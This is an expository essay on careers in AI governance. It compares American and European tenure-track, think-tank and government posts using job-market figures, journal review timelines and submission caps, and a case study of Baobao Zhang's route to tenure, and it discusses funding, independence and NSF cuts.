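# Tenure-track professorships, think tanks and government as careers in AI governance

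## What the posts are and how people get them

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, together with the study of them. It is a young field. In 2019, when most policymakers gave AI little thought, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, began to work on export controls for it. Within a few years they were testifying to Congress on the subject, according to *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The nonprofit encourages people to enter this field, so its guide may be slightly too enthusiastic.

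Most people who work on AI governance outside the AI companies are employed by a university, a think tank or a government. The subject matter overlaps a great deal, but the contracts and the rules about who may apply differ.

### Three employers

A professor does research, teaches, and sits on the committees that run a department. In the United States, the standard route is the tenure track, a probationary university post that usually lasts about six years and ends in permanent appointment or dismissal. The permanent appointment is called tenure, and a university can end it only for cause or in narrow circumstances such as a financial emergency. Many academics, such as lecturers, visiting professors and postdoctoral fellows (recent PhDs on short research contracts), hold non-tenure-track posts. These are fixed-term or renewable and carry no promise of a tenure decision.

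Think tank staff produce policy research for decision-makers. They write reports, brief clients and run seminars, usually in teams drawn from several disciplines. Government staff write shorter pieces, such as memos and briefings, on quicker timelines, and do a good deal of administration. These descriptions come from *Pushing the Boundaries of Your PhD*, a chapter by Gilbert, Gubitz and colleagues, four political scientists with jobs off the usual academic path. The chapter says policy jobs pay as much as, or more than, most comparable tenure-track posts, but it gives no figures and dates from about 2022, before federal hiring fell. It also warns that some employers, above all in national security, must approve anything their staff publish.

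Think-tank contracts can be short. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent nonprofit that began at Oxford, hires Research Fellows for two years, with possible renewal, and Research Scholars for one. Fellows are experienced researchers who mentor others, but their job security is closer to a postdoctoral fellow's than to a tenured professor's.

Job security in government depends on the kind of post. Career civil servants stay when the administration changes, but the president can dismiss political appointees at any time, and they leave no later than the president does. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* lists long hours, low job security and high turnover among the drawbacks of the career path as a whole, and adds that staff often have to rebuild working relationships as colleagues and bosses change jobs.

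Some employers fit more than one of these categories. CSET's researchers work for a university and write for policymakers, but they are not on the tenure track. Faculty at military colleges such as the Air Force Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School are both academics and government employees. People interested in AI and security tend to overlook these colleges. Gilbert and colleagues, two of whom taught at the Air Force Academy, describe very stable jobs with competitive salaries and close contact with policymakers. In exchange, faculty teach heavily, have no research assistants, and must clear their writing with a public affairs office.

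### From doctorate to tenure

In the United States, candidates earn a doctorate, often hold one or more postdoctoral posts, and then join the tenure track as assistant professors. The first contract usually covers only part of the probationary period, and a review around the midpoint determines whether it is renewed. For example, a University of Chicago advertisement in JBHE's *Political Science Jobs* for an assistant professor of climate politics offers a renewable initial term of four years.

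Tenure-track professors have a fixed number of years, called the tenure clock, before the tenure decision. Near the end of that period, the department asks scholars at other universities to judge the candidate's published work, which at research universities counts for more than anything else. The tenured members of the department then vote, and a dean, a university committee and the provost or president review the result. A successful candidate normally becomes an associate professor. One who is denied tenure usually gets a final year of salary to find another job.

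In Britain, Parliament ended tenure for new appointments in the Education Reform Act 1988, and a new lecturer now typically receives an open-ended contract with a few years' probation. Probation is easier to pass than an American tenure review, but it leads to less protection because the university can later make the post redundant. Systems on the continent vary. In France a *maître de conférences* becomes a permanent civil servant after a year's probation, whereas a German junior professorship can last six years and leads to a permanent chair only if the university attached a tenure track to it.

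### Political science and international relations

Candidates need a PhD or must be about to finish one, and a postdoctoral post helps at the stronger departments. Departments usually advertise almost a year ahead. Emory University's *Tenure Track Assistant Professor* (2026), for example, advertised a post in American politics on 1 September 2026 that starts on 1 August 2027. The American Political Science Association (APSA) runs the discipline's main job database, eJobs. In August 2026, eJobs let job-seekers send a short message of interest to up to three employers, which helps departments identify serious candidates but guarantees nothing.

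APSA published two sets of figures for the most recent hiring year. The autumn and winter figures are in *eJobs Data* (2026), and the half-year figures are in a July report (APSA, 2026).

| Postings on eJobs | Tenure-track | Other | Tenure-track, a year earlier | Other, a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to February 2026 | 265 | 238 | 313 | 269 |
| January to June 2026 | 93 | 169 | 97 | 183 |

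The tenure-track count in the bottom row is low because departments advertise permanent posts in late summer and autumn for the following academic year, and by spring most of the remaining openings are temporary. Counting January and February once, the two reports give 650 postings of all kinds from September 2025 to June 2026, down a tenth from 721 a year earlier. APSA attributes the spring decline mainly to temporary posts. But from September to February, the months that matter most for a career, tenure-track jobs accounted for 48 of the 79 postings lost compared with the previous year.

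The most recent total for a full year is slightly older and comes from a different job board. The Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA, 2025) counted 1,188 full-time academic posts in the United States between July 2024 and June 2025. Of these, 653 were tenure-track, including 408 for assistant professors, the rank a newcomer can realistically expect. Another 240 were postdoctoral posts and other fellowships. The total rose 9.4% from the previous year, but the tenure-track share fell slightly.

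International relations made up 17% of MPSA's faculty postings (161) and public policy 12% (113). In APSA's figures for the first half of 2026, international relations' share was 12.6%, and public policy grew more than any other subfield. The August 2026 issue of APSA's monthly job bulletin had 224 listings, 20 of them in public policy.

It is harder to say how many of these jobs are about AI, because neither association uses AI as a category. The closest category in the MPSA data is science and technology policy, which employers named 36 times under public policy, second only to environmental policy. They also named science and technology politics 14 times under international relations, compared with 61 times for international security. Most of those 50 science and technology mentions probably had nothing to do with AI in particular. Posts with AI in the title are therefore rare, and job-seekers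 usually apply as scholars of security, regulation or public opinion who draw their cases from AI.

The number of advertised jobs also doesn't measure a candidate's chance of getting one. Gilbert and colleagues cite survey evidence that only a minority of political science PhDs go straight into a tenure-track post, and that this minority is shrinking. Nearly half of MPSA's faculty jobs were in the South, with 110 in Texas and 39 in the District of Columbia, so someone who wants to teach and stay close to federal policymakers is competing for a very small share of them.

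### Economics

Economics has the most centralised market of the four fields. Candidates need a PhD and one polished piece of research, the job market paper. *Job markets, plural* advises them to finish it by the end of September and to have presented it several times by the end of November. The American Economic Association (AEA) keeps a shared database of openings and a clearing house for applications, and its *Committee on the Job Market* recommends that candidates and employers use both. Interviews are online. According to its *ASSA 2026 Job Market Information*, the AEA also runs a signalling scheme like APSA's and a late "scramble" for employers with unfilled posts and candidates still looking. Europe has a parallel market with its own interview dates.

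The economics hiring system works well, but there are far fewer jobs to fill. In autumn 2025, Cawley, Perlman and colleagues asked department chairs about their hiring plans for *Survey of hiring plans of U.S. Economics Departments* (2025). Almost 30% reported a hiring freeze. The average department planned to hire 0.52 assistant professors, down from 0.69 the previous year and 0.81 the year before that. The drop was steeper in departments that train PhD students, where most research careers begin, to 0.66 from a little over one. Only about a third of the chairs replied, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but job advertisements have also fallen. The economist John List's tally, in Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025), shows full-time academic postings in the United States down 33% in a year. The *Financial Times* columnist Soumaya Keynes writes that they halved between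 2019 and 2025, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Soumaya Keynes on the bleak labor market for economists* (2026).

The commentator Chris Brunet gives a rougher count in absolute numbers. Using the AEA's listings before the season was over, he estimated that there were about 400 permanent academic openings, tenured and tenure-track, in 2025, compared with 631 in 2022 (Brunet 2025). Hires are fewer than openings. The University of Arkansas' *2026-2027 New PhD Labor Market Survey Report* found that 63 of the 147 institutions that responded had hired a total of 125 new PhDs on the tenure track for 2025-26, the season before the sharpest fall.

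Some economics job advertisements mention AI, usually as one topic among many. Columbia University's *Post-Doctoral Research Scholar in Economics* (2026), advertised in October, offers $90,000 for up to a year of work under Joseph Stiglitz. The topics include sovereign debt, market power, and the effects of AI on growth and income distribution.

### Law and public policy schools

Law schools do not require a PhD. They look for a law degree, published articles and, increasingly, experience after law school, such as a further degree or a fellowship. *So You Want to Be an Environmental Law Professor*, which studied people who won tenure-track posts in that field between 2011 and 2022, found that 79% had a further degree and 81% had held a fellowship or visiting post. On average they had left law school about nine years earlier, although the most common gap was five years. Environmental law is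 a fair guide to AI law because both are regulatory fields with a technical side, but hiring in AI law may differ.

The entry-level market for law professors is small but, by the standards of 2026, fairly healthy. Sarah Lawsky, a law professor, compiles the yearly count of new hires. TaxProf Blog's *Prof. Lawsky’s Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)* (2026) gives 105 tenure-track hires at 75 schools, and University of Illinois College of Law's *Lawsky updates Entry-Level Law School Hiring Report* gives 108 from another version of the same data. Both numbers are above the average of 76 a year for 2014 to 2021 and below the average of 122 for 2022 to 2025. Lawsky counts people hired, while the APSA figures count posts advertised, so the ratio between them doesn't show the relative size of the two markets.

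Where a candidate studied matters a great deal. In many years, as much as half of the new hires come from six law schools (Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Chicago, NYU and Columbia), according to the legal philosopher Brian Leiter in Leiter Reports' *Lawsky’s Entry-Level Hiring Report for 25-26* (2026). But the number of professors a school produces is a poor guide to any one graduate's chances. Leiter notes that more than 80% of Chicago's alumni on the market found a post this year, while NYU places a quarter or fewer of its candidates in most years because it sends so many.

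Public policy schools don't require a degree in any one field. Their tenure-track posts go mostly to people with doctorates in economics, political science or a related field, and candidates have to satisfy colleagues from all of these fields. The schools also hire "professors of practice", who are former officials and other practitioners teaching off the tenure track. MPSA counted only 24 such openings in 2024-25. Hiring is more active for temporary posts, with postdoctoral posts in public policy rising from 22 to 54 in a single year.

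### Getting into a think tank

Think tanks and research nonprofits care less about degrees than about previous work, though some posts require a master's or a doctorate. 80,000 Hours calls previous research experience, which can come from a job, a university course, an internship or an independent project, the most important qualification for a research post. Its guide advises people with neither credentials nor contacts to write analyses of AI policy questions, publish them on a blog and send them to people whose judgment they respect. If a month or so of this brings no encouragement, the guide suggests looking for a fellowship or a graduate programme instead.

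Graduate students can take a more conventional route through paid summer placements, such as those at the research organisations RAND and CNA. Gilbert and colleagues say that organisations often use these placements to find permanent hires.

GovAI's three-month fellowships serve much the same purpose for AI governance. It took applications until 22 November 2026 for its summer 2027 rounds in London and Washington, and it accepts candidates of any nationality. The Washington cohort has about 20 people. London also has an "applied" track for people who would rather not do research, which GovAI offers because the roles most in demand in the field include operations and communications staff, research managers and people who deal with policymakers. Doctoral students may therefore be wrong to assume that the shortage is of researchers like themselves.

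The odds of getting a think-tank job are hard to state because no association counts openings the way APSA counts academic ones. The timetable is easier for applicants, though, because think tanks advertise when they have the money and the need, while universities hire once a year, nearly a year before the job starts.

### Getting into government

Most US federal posts require citizenship. Some congressional offices can hire permanent residents, though 80,000 Hours notes that these jobs are harder for them to get. Intelligence and defence jobs usually require a security clearance, which also requires citizenship and can take many months. Current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana in states that have legalised it, will generally disqualify an applicant.

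Congressional posts are nearly always partisan, and political appointees almost always need ties to the party that holds the White House. A past donation can be enough to identify someone with one party, which academics who hope to advise whoever is in power should know before donating.

People who work in Congress usually start on the personal staff of a member interested in AI. After a few years, they often move to committee staff, who do more of the drafting of bills. 80,000 Hours advises against starting in a junior civil service job at an agency, because promotion to an influential post takes so long. A policy master's, a law degree or a relevant PhD lets a person enter at a higher level. State governments move faster than the federal government and attract fewer applicants, but a federal law could override their work.

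The other way in is a policy fellowship, a funded placement in a government office or think tank, often for one or two years. Well-known American examples are the Horizon Fellowship, the science and technology policy fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and TechCongress, which places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices. 80,000 Hours recommends all of these, but its list still includes the Presidential Management Fellowship, which President Trump ordered an end to in February 2025. That programme was for decades a main route into the civil service for people with new graduate degrees. Applicants should confirm with each programme that it has a round open.

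Its closure was part of a wider contraction. In List's tally, federal openings for economists fell 71% in 2025, twice as steeply as academic openings. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that federal hiring of new law graduates also plunged. Government is therefore a poor fallback after a failed academic job search, at least in the United States for now.

Two events in 2026, however, should create jobs. In August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots and much else. To enforce them, it needs people who can test a model, read a company's safety documents critically and defend a decision in court. Its posts are generally open only to EU citizens. In September the White House concluded an accord with AI companies. Because the companies are making the commitments, the first new jobs from the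 accord are more likely to be at the companies than in government. It is still unclear how many posts either event will create.

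## Publishing and teaching before tenure

An assistant professor on a six-year tenure clock has about five years to build a case, because outside reviewers normally read the file during the sixth. Those reviewers give a lot of weight to published research. This is awkward for someone who studies AI, because a journal can take two years to accept a paper, and by then the developer may have replaced the system the paper describes.

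### What committees count

Political science departments count both books and articles, and many don't say how many they expect. Boston University's *Department of Political Science Expectations for Tenure and Promotion* (2023) gives general guidelines that list books, articles in the discipline's leading journals and articles in the journals of a candidate's subfield. Some departments are more specific. The University of Southern Mississippi (2017) told candidates that one single-author book should generally be enough, and that a book weighs about as much as four or five good peer-reviewed articles or chapters. Creighton University's *Scholarship Expectations for Tenure and Promotion* lists at least four peer-reviewed articles as one of several signs that a candidate has met the standard. Leading research departments usually expect more, in more selective journals.

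Policy reports help a little with tenure. Loyola University Chicago wants articles in well-known refereed journals, but its committee also looks at "applied political science monographs", the nearest thing on its list to a think-tank report. Creighton mainly requires work that has been reviewed by peers or a scholarly press, and most think-tank reports have not been. Before tenure, it makes sense to base policy reports on research that will also produce an article.

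Conference papers cause more confusion because the term means different things in different fields. In political science, it means a draft that the author presents to a panel. Loyola expects its faculty to give such papers and classes them with invited lectures. In computer science, it means a peer-reviewed paper in conference proceedings, which are a main place to publish and reject many submissions. People in AI governance publish in both fields, so a political scientist may have to explain to colleagues why a computer science conference paper should count alongside journal articles.

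Economics departments value articles and care very little about books. Five journals matter most: *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. Economists read each other's work mainly as working papers, but these earn little credit at tenure until a journal accepts them. According to *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022), even an invitation to revise counts for little, because so many papers that receive one never appear in the journal that invited the revision.

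Law schools count long articles in law reviews, usually several. An economist and a lawyer on a public policy school's committee may disagree about what a good publication is. Anyone with an offer from such a school should ask for its written criteria and for the publication lists of the last few people who got tenure there.

### How a journal accepts a paper

The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS), one of the most selective journals in the discipline, received 1,317 submissions in 2024, according to its editors that year (Dolan and Lawless 2025, *Annual Report to the Executive Council of the Midwest Political Science Association*). Staff first check each manuscript's format, and authors take about six days to fix any problems. Editors then read the manuscript. They rejected 49% of manuscripts at this stage without consulting reviewers, known as a desk rejection, after an average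 of four days.

The remaining manuscripts went to outside scholars, who took 35 days on average to return a review. The editors need at least two reviews to reject a paper and usually want three before they invite a revision. They invited revisions of 9% of new manuscripts and accepted almost none outright. Of the revised papers, the editors accepted 64%, asked for another revision of 22% and rejected 14%. The overall acceptance rate was 7%.

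Authors waited an average of 35 days for a first decision, but few waited close to 35 days. If half the manuscripts came back in four days, the others must have taken about nine weeks on average. The pattern held in 2025. Berinsky and Reiter (2025) give a desk-rejection rate of 54% for January to early September in *Mid-Year Report to the Executive Council of the Midwest Political Science Association*. First decisions took 29 days, a figure that leaves out papers still under review.

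Desk rejection is even more common at the *American Political Science Review* (APSR), where Dolan and Lawless put the rate at 70%. The journal received a record 1,711 submissions in 2024, and its editors now make more of the early decisions themselves to spare reviewers (American Political Science Review, 2025). They also let authors whose papers are rejected after review take the reviews to one of 30 other journals, if the reviewers agree, so these authors may not have to start the review process over.

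Economics is much slower. Hadavand and colleagues measured the time from submission to acceptance for papers published in 2012 and 2013. The mean was more than two years at five leading economics journals, slightly more than one year at three other social science journals (the APSR and two in psychology), and six months at *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In 2020 the economics mean was slightly higher. These figures cover only the journal that accepted the paper, so authors who had first been rejected elsewhere waited longer.

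Authors cause much of the delay. Hadavand and colleagues obtained the full history of 241 articles at three of the top five journals, and the typical article went through three rounds. Articles that moved at a typical speed spent about ten months with the journal and ten with their authors. The slowest tenth spent 18 months with the journal and 26 with their authors.

Hamermesh sat on a promotion committee at the University of Texas and repeatedly saw economists come up for tenure with very little published compared with candidates from fields that publish faster. In *The pace of economics publishing* (American Economic Association, 2024), he advises young economists to choose a second journal before they submit to the first. If the first rejects the paper, he advises against spending time on every comment, since the next referees will raise different points. Young economists can also try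 *AER: Insights*, which either rejects papers or accepts them with at most minor revisions.

Students run most American law reviews and choose the articles. Authors can send one article to dozens of reviews at once, which journals in the other fields forbid, and most submit in late winter or late summer. An author with an offer from one review then asks more prestigious ones to decide quickly. An article can be accepted within weeks, although it may not appear in print for most of a year. But students seldom know enough to catch a technical mistake about AI. A political scientist could use a law review to get an argument accepted fast, but should first check whether their department counts law review articles as refereed publications.

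### Submission caps

Since 4 November 2026, AJPS has limited each author to three submissions in any twelve-month period. Coauthored papers count in full for every author, and each person can ask for one extra submission per calendar year. Reiter and Berinsky (2026) explain in *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* that AI has made papers much easier to produce. Submissions rose 19% between 2025 and 2026, and one scholar submitted six manuscripts in four months.

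The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART 2026) started a one-year trial of a stricter cap on submissions in July. From 2027, authors may submit three manuscripts per calendar year, but they lose the third submission if the editors desk-reject the first two. The journal received 45 to 50 manuscripts a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026, and its editors blame generative AI for most of the increase.

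They are probably right, though the evidence from other journals is less clear. Dahl (2026), who runs the manuscript system ScholarOne, reports that submissions rose 33% in a year across the journals that use it, and 81% at the smallest ones. Dahl points out that careless AI-written papers and honest growth in research would each produce this pattern.

The AJPS cap will rarely stop an assistant professor directly, since Reiter and Berinsky know of nobody who has recently published more than three articles there in a year. But it could easily stop one whose senior coauthor has already made three submissions, because the whole team would then have to wait, get a waiver or submit elsewhere. Large survey teams are common in AI governance, so junior members should settle early which papers will go to AJPS.

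### A paper on a proposed rule

Suppose a US agency proposes a rule on AI models at the start of January 2027 and accepts public comments for 60 days. A political scientist takes six months to write a paper about it. Two journals reject the paper after ten weeks each, roughly the wait for a reviewed paper at AJPS, and each time the author submits it to the next journal the same day. The third journal accepts it after thirteen months, close to the average for the three social science journals above. The last column of the table assumes that AI tools cut the writing time to two months and change nothing else.

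| Step | Six months to write | Two months to write |
|---|---|---|
| Author finishes the draft and posts it as a working paper | July 2027 | March 2027 |
| First journal rejects it | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| Second journal rejects it | November 2027 | July 2027 |
| Third journal accepts it | December 2028 | August 2028 |

A think-tank analyst who spends four weeks writing a memo and two more having colleagues check it would finish in mid-February 2027, about two weeks before comments close. The professor's article would arrive 22 months after the memo. If the professor were an economist and the third journal took two years, as is typical in that field, the article would arrive around the end of 2029. The professor could write a memo too, but it would do little to help them get tenure.

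Posting a working paper gets the research to readers 17 months before acceptance. In this example, that is still too late for the comment period, although officials might see the paper while they draft the final rule. Hadavand and colleagues doubt that working papers make up for slow journals, because working papers lack the authority of peer review and there are too many to follow. These problems matter most for an assistant professor whose name readers don't yet know.

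AI tools help more with the author's share of the work, speeding up coding, data analysis and literature searches. They could also shorten the ten months a typical economics author spends on revisions. But they don't make volunteer reviewers available sooner, and the extra manuscripts they produce compete for the same reviewers. Journals also restrict their use. AJPS guidelines from 2026 required authors to disclose any AI use and asked them not to draft literature reviews, theory sections or interpretations with it. The editors have since revised the policy and describe political scientists as sharply divided on the question.

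### A doctorate begun in 2027

A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 might take five or six years to finish it, spend one or two as a postdoctoral fellow and then begin a six-year tenure clock. The tenure decision would come between 2039 and 2041. This assumes that the student finds a tenure-track post at the first attempt, and many don't.

Syracuse University's *2.41 No Other Means of Acquiring Tenure* allows the tenure clock to stop for events such as parental, medical or military leave, and sometimes for unusual service to the university. Its examples don't include a year in government, so anyone who wants a policy fellowship before tenure should get a written agreement about the clock. Syracuse considers each candidate for tenure only once, according to its *2.32 Processes and Limitations*, so a paper accepted a month too late may never help the candidate's case.

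A decision in 2040 is very far off by the standards of AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The student in this example would still be in the first term then.

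Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. That falls in the middle of the tenure window, so even on this forecast there is about an even chance that AI will be able to do a professor's job by the time the tenure committee votes.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer the best case for the long route in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of governance research is open-ended. If they are right, there will be plenty of work in 2040 for people who understand how institutions adapt,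 and universities may well still be granting tenure.

The route is still risky, even though institutions change slowly. AJPS had no AI policy until 2025 and was rationing submissions by the end of 2026. If AI can write a competent article in an afternoon, tenure committees will learn very little from counting articles, and nobody can say what they will count instead. A doctorate begun in 2027 therefore has to be worth doing for the research, training and contacts of its first few years, with tenure as a bonus. Starting on the tenure track in 2027 is much easier to justify for someone who already has a PhD, because their tenure decision would come around 2033.

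### Baobao Zhang's route to tenure

Baobao Zhang studies what the public, officials and AI researchers think about AI and how governments should respond to it. She finished her PhD in political science at Yale in 2020, held postdoctoral posts at MIT and Cornell, and joined Syracuse University's Maxwell School as a tenure-track assistant professor in autumn 2021. By then she had done much of the publishing she would need for tenure. Her August 2021 CV lists 13 peer-reviewed papers, including one forthcoming. She returned to Cornell for 2022–23 on a fellowship.

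Baobao Zhang was an associate professor in August 2025, according to Youngman (2025) in *Baobao Zhang Awarded NSF CAREER Grant to Study Generative AI*. Promotion to associate professor at Maxwell normally brings tenure, as it did for the four people named by the Maxwell School (2024) and the four named in *Maxwell School Announces Faculty Promotions for 2026-27* (Youngman, 2026). Zhang is in neither group, so she most likely received tenure in the 2025 round, four years after she arrived.

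Zhang got there without an article in AJPS or the APSR, at least according to her July 2023 CV. It lists papers in specialist political science journals such as *Political Analysis*, general science and medical journals, and the proceedings of a computer science conference on AI and ethics. Many have several coauthors. Her case is encouraging for people whose work doesn't fit the discipline's leading journals, but it is only one, and other departments might have judged the same list differently.

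Zhang often published the same research twice, quickly for policymakers and later for scholars. She and Allan Dafoe, who left Yale without waiting for tenure, released a survey of American attitudes to AI as a GovAI report in January 2019, and a peer-reviewed conference paper followed in 2020. Her experiment on whether the threat of automation changes people's policy preferences received press coverage as a working paper, a year before it appeared in conference proceedings. Other projects took longer. She and her coauthors presented a paper on survey experiments at a conference in 2014 and published it in 2018. Her 2022 and 2023 surveys of local officials appeared in a journal in 2025.

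Grants paid for much of this. As a doctoral student, she and Dafoe received $250,000 from a fund for AI ethics and governance. In 2025 the National Science Foundation awarded her $567,491 to study generative AI at work. Syracuse University's *Who Gets to Govern AI?* describes plans to survey 1,500 workers and hold interviews and workshops with 40.

Her most direct work with policymakers also came before tenure. In 2022 the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences gave her a $200,000 fellowship, and its *Baobao Zhang* describes the project as a public assembly on high-risk AI. She and her team chose 40 people from 2,000 survey respondents to reflect the diversity of the American public. The participants spent 40 hours on Zoom, where they heard computer scientists, policy analysts and other experts explain the technology and the policy problems, then debated and made recommendations. They judged general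 AI systems riskier than systems built for one task because general systems are harder to predict.

In December 2023, Zhang and three colleagues presented the assembly to staff of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, according to the Maxwell School's profile *Baobao Zhang*. None of the journal articles selected for the profile is about the assembly. The assembly may have done more for her standing with policymakers and funders than for her publication list.

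### What teaching costs and yields

Zhang taught three courses in her first year at Syracuse: AI governance for advanced undergraduates, introductory American government, and quantitative methods for PhD students. Preparing three new courses at three levels is a lot of work. In 2025–26 she still taught American government, but her other courses were all on AI, including seminars for undergraduates and graduate students.

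For a professor teaching two courses a term, each course might take three hours of class a week, six of preparation, and two of marking and meetings with students. That comes to 22 hours a week, or 660 over a 30-week teaching year, about a third of a full-time job. If the professor has taught both courses before and preparation takes half as long, the total falls to 480 hours. This saves more than four working weeks, enough to revise a paper. New faculty should therefore ask to repeat courses, and to teach at least one on their own research. Teaching loads vary a great deal, and a professor at a college with four courses a term may have little time for research outside the summer.

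In return, professors train people who go on to work in the field. Roman Saladino, a political science undergraduate at Syracuse, approached Zhang about AI and politics. She mentored him and hired him in summer 2024 to classify news articles about AI and work. He went on to a doctorate in information studies. Kate Mays, a postdoctoral researcher whom Zhang supervised, helped present the assembly in Congress.

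Zhang had a similar start. As a doctoral student she taught on Dafoe's methods course at Yale in 2016, and the two wrote several papers together. Think tanks train people too, but mostly those who have already decided to work on AI policy. A professor teaching undergraduates can reach students who have never considered it. The benefit takes years to appear, since a first-year student in 2027 won't graduate until about 2031. A tenure committee will also give that benefit much less weight than another good article.

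## Independence and credibility in each kind of post

Independence can mean freedom to choose the question, freedom to publish the answer, or freedom from the funder's interests. Many people have one without the others. A professor with a grant from an AI company can usually publish whatever the research finds, but has a reason to avoid questions the company would dislike. A government analyst has no company to please but may never get permission to publish.

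### What tenure protects

Most American universities base their academic freedom rules on a statement agreed in 1940 by the American Association of University Professors and a group of colleges. Under it, professors are free to research and publish as long as they do the rest of their job adequately, and a university should not punish them for what they say as citizens. Tenure makes this enforceable. A tenured political scientist can spend five years studying export controls on AI chips, conclude that the controls backfire and tell Congress so, and the university would need some other good cause to dismiss them. In Britain, the 1988 law that ended tenure for new appointments also protected academics from losing their jobs for questioning received wisdom or holding unpopular opinions.

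Assistant professors have the same freedom on paper, but a university that dislikes their views can deny them tenure and blame the quality of their research. This is hard to prove and probably rare. A more common pressure comes from the senior scholars who will review their tenure case. An assistant professor who wants to spend two years on how a small agency should audit chatbots has to consider whether those reviewers will find the subject interesting. Lecturers and postdocs have even less protection, since a university can let their contracts run out without giving a reason.

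Some states have also weakened tenure at their public universities. Texas, a large employer of political scientists, passed a law in 2023 that requires regular reviews of tenured faculty and allows dismissal for, among other things, unprofessional conduct that harms the university. A 2024 Indiana law requires trustees to deny tenure to candidates they judge unlikely to foster intellectual diversity. These laws came out of arguments about race, gender and politics in the classroom and had little to do with AI, but their wording is broad enough that it could apply to anyone whose work angers a state government. Candidates therefore have good reason to read the state's law before they accept an offer.

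### Who pays for academic research

Tenure protects a professor's salary, but a large study, such as a survey of several thousand people, needs outside funding. AI companies can offer money, computing power and access to their models, but they have a commercial stake in the findings. Philanthropies rarely do, though those that fund AI work often hold firm views about AI's dangers. Either kind of funder can shape research without editing it, by choosing which proposals to fund and which researchers to fund again. A professor who takes such money should make sure the grant agreement guarantees the right to publish without the funder's approval.

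Federal grants used to be the obvious alternative. The National Science Foundation (NSF), one of Baobao Zhang's funders, chooses projects through peer review and has no product to sell. Its Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences Directorate provides nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in those fields, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026).

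That money is now in doubt. In spring 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,660 NSF grants, just under 20% of them from the social science directorate, according to AERA, an association of education researchers that is suing over the cancellations. In December the NSF announced that it would dissolve the divisions inside its directorates and regroup them into sections (AERA, *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*). The social science directorate was still making this change when the president's April 2026 budget request proposed abolishing the directorate. NSF leaders told staff almost at once that they intended to shut it down, according to *NSF Taking Steps to Diminish, if not Dismantle, SBE Directorate* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations.

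The NSF then began to leave the social sciences out of its programmes. In August it published 12 calls for basic research, none of them from the social sciences directorate. Its new graduate fellowship competition dropped political science, international relations, public policy, science policy, and law and social science from its eligible fields (COSSA, *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility*, 2026). These are most of the fields from which people enter AI governance. McMurray's *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (2026) reports that the agency has also not replaced programme officers who left.

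Brian Stone, who has been running the NSF without a confirmed director, defends the wider changes in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026). He describes fewer and simpler funding calls and more support for early-career researchers. He also notes that industry and philanthropy now play a growing role in research. That growing role is part of the problem for social scientists who study AI companies.

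The directorate could still survive. Researchers and faculty sued in November, arguing that the NSF had no right to close it unilaterally (Spitalniak, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*, 2026). The House spending bill would cut the NSF by about 20%, rather than the nearly 55% the president requested, and neither endorses nor forbids the closure (COSSA, *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026). Congress has encouraged the directorate to support research on how organisations should deploy AI, in report language collected by FABBS (2026). Stone leaves at the end of the year. The Senate committee chair cancelled a vote on the nominee for director, so the decision will probably fall to the next Senate, which Democrats will lead (AIP, *The Week of Nov 23, 2026*, 2026).

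An assistant professor starting in 2027 should therefore not plan research that depends on an NSF grant. Professors who turn to companies and foundations instead will still be free to publish, but they will rely on much the same funders as think-tank staff.

### Think tanks and their funders

Think-tank researchers have less freedom than professors to choose their research questions. They usually work on programmes that a director designed and a funder agreed to support. Most can publish their findings after internal review, though a government client may restrict publication of research it commissioned. Funding is their weak point, because many organisations that work on advanced AI depend on the same few donors.

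The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. That total covers technical research and universities as well as policy work. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. It describes a small community in which funders and researchers often know each other socially, and argues that a few ideas can come to dominate as a result. A researcher in that community can know which conclusions would make the next grant harder to get without being told.

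In 2017 the think tank New America, which had received large donations from Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt, parted with a team that had praised a European fine against Google. New America denied that Google was involved and blamed the team leader's conduct. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, but New America's reputation suffered anyway.

The usual remedy is disclosure. American charities don't have to name their donors publicly, so think tanks that do so choose to. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts about AI. Its report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), names the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, as a supporter. Readers can take this support into account when they judge the survey's questions and the report's conclusions.

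Disclosing funding sources doesn't reveal the projects that nobody proposed because no funder would have wanted them. Stricter funding policies help more. A think tank can refuse money from companies it studies, limit the share of its budget that any one donor provides, and keep donors from seeing drafts before publication. Applicants should ask about these policies and about what happened the last time a funder disliked a report, since an answer with a name and a date is better evidence than the policy on the website.

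### Officials
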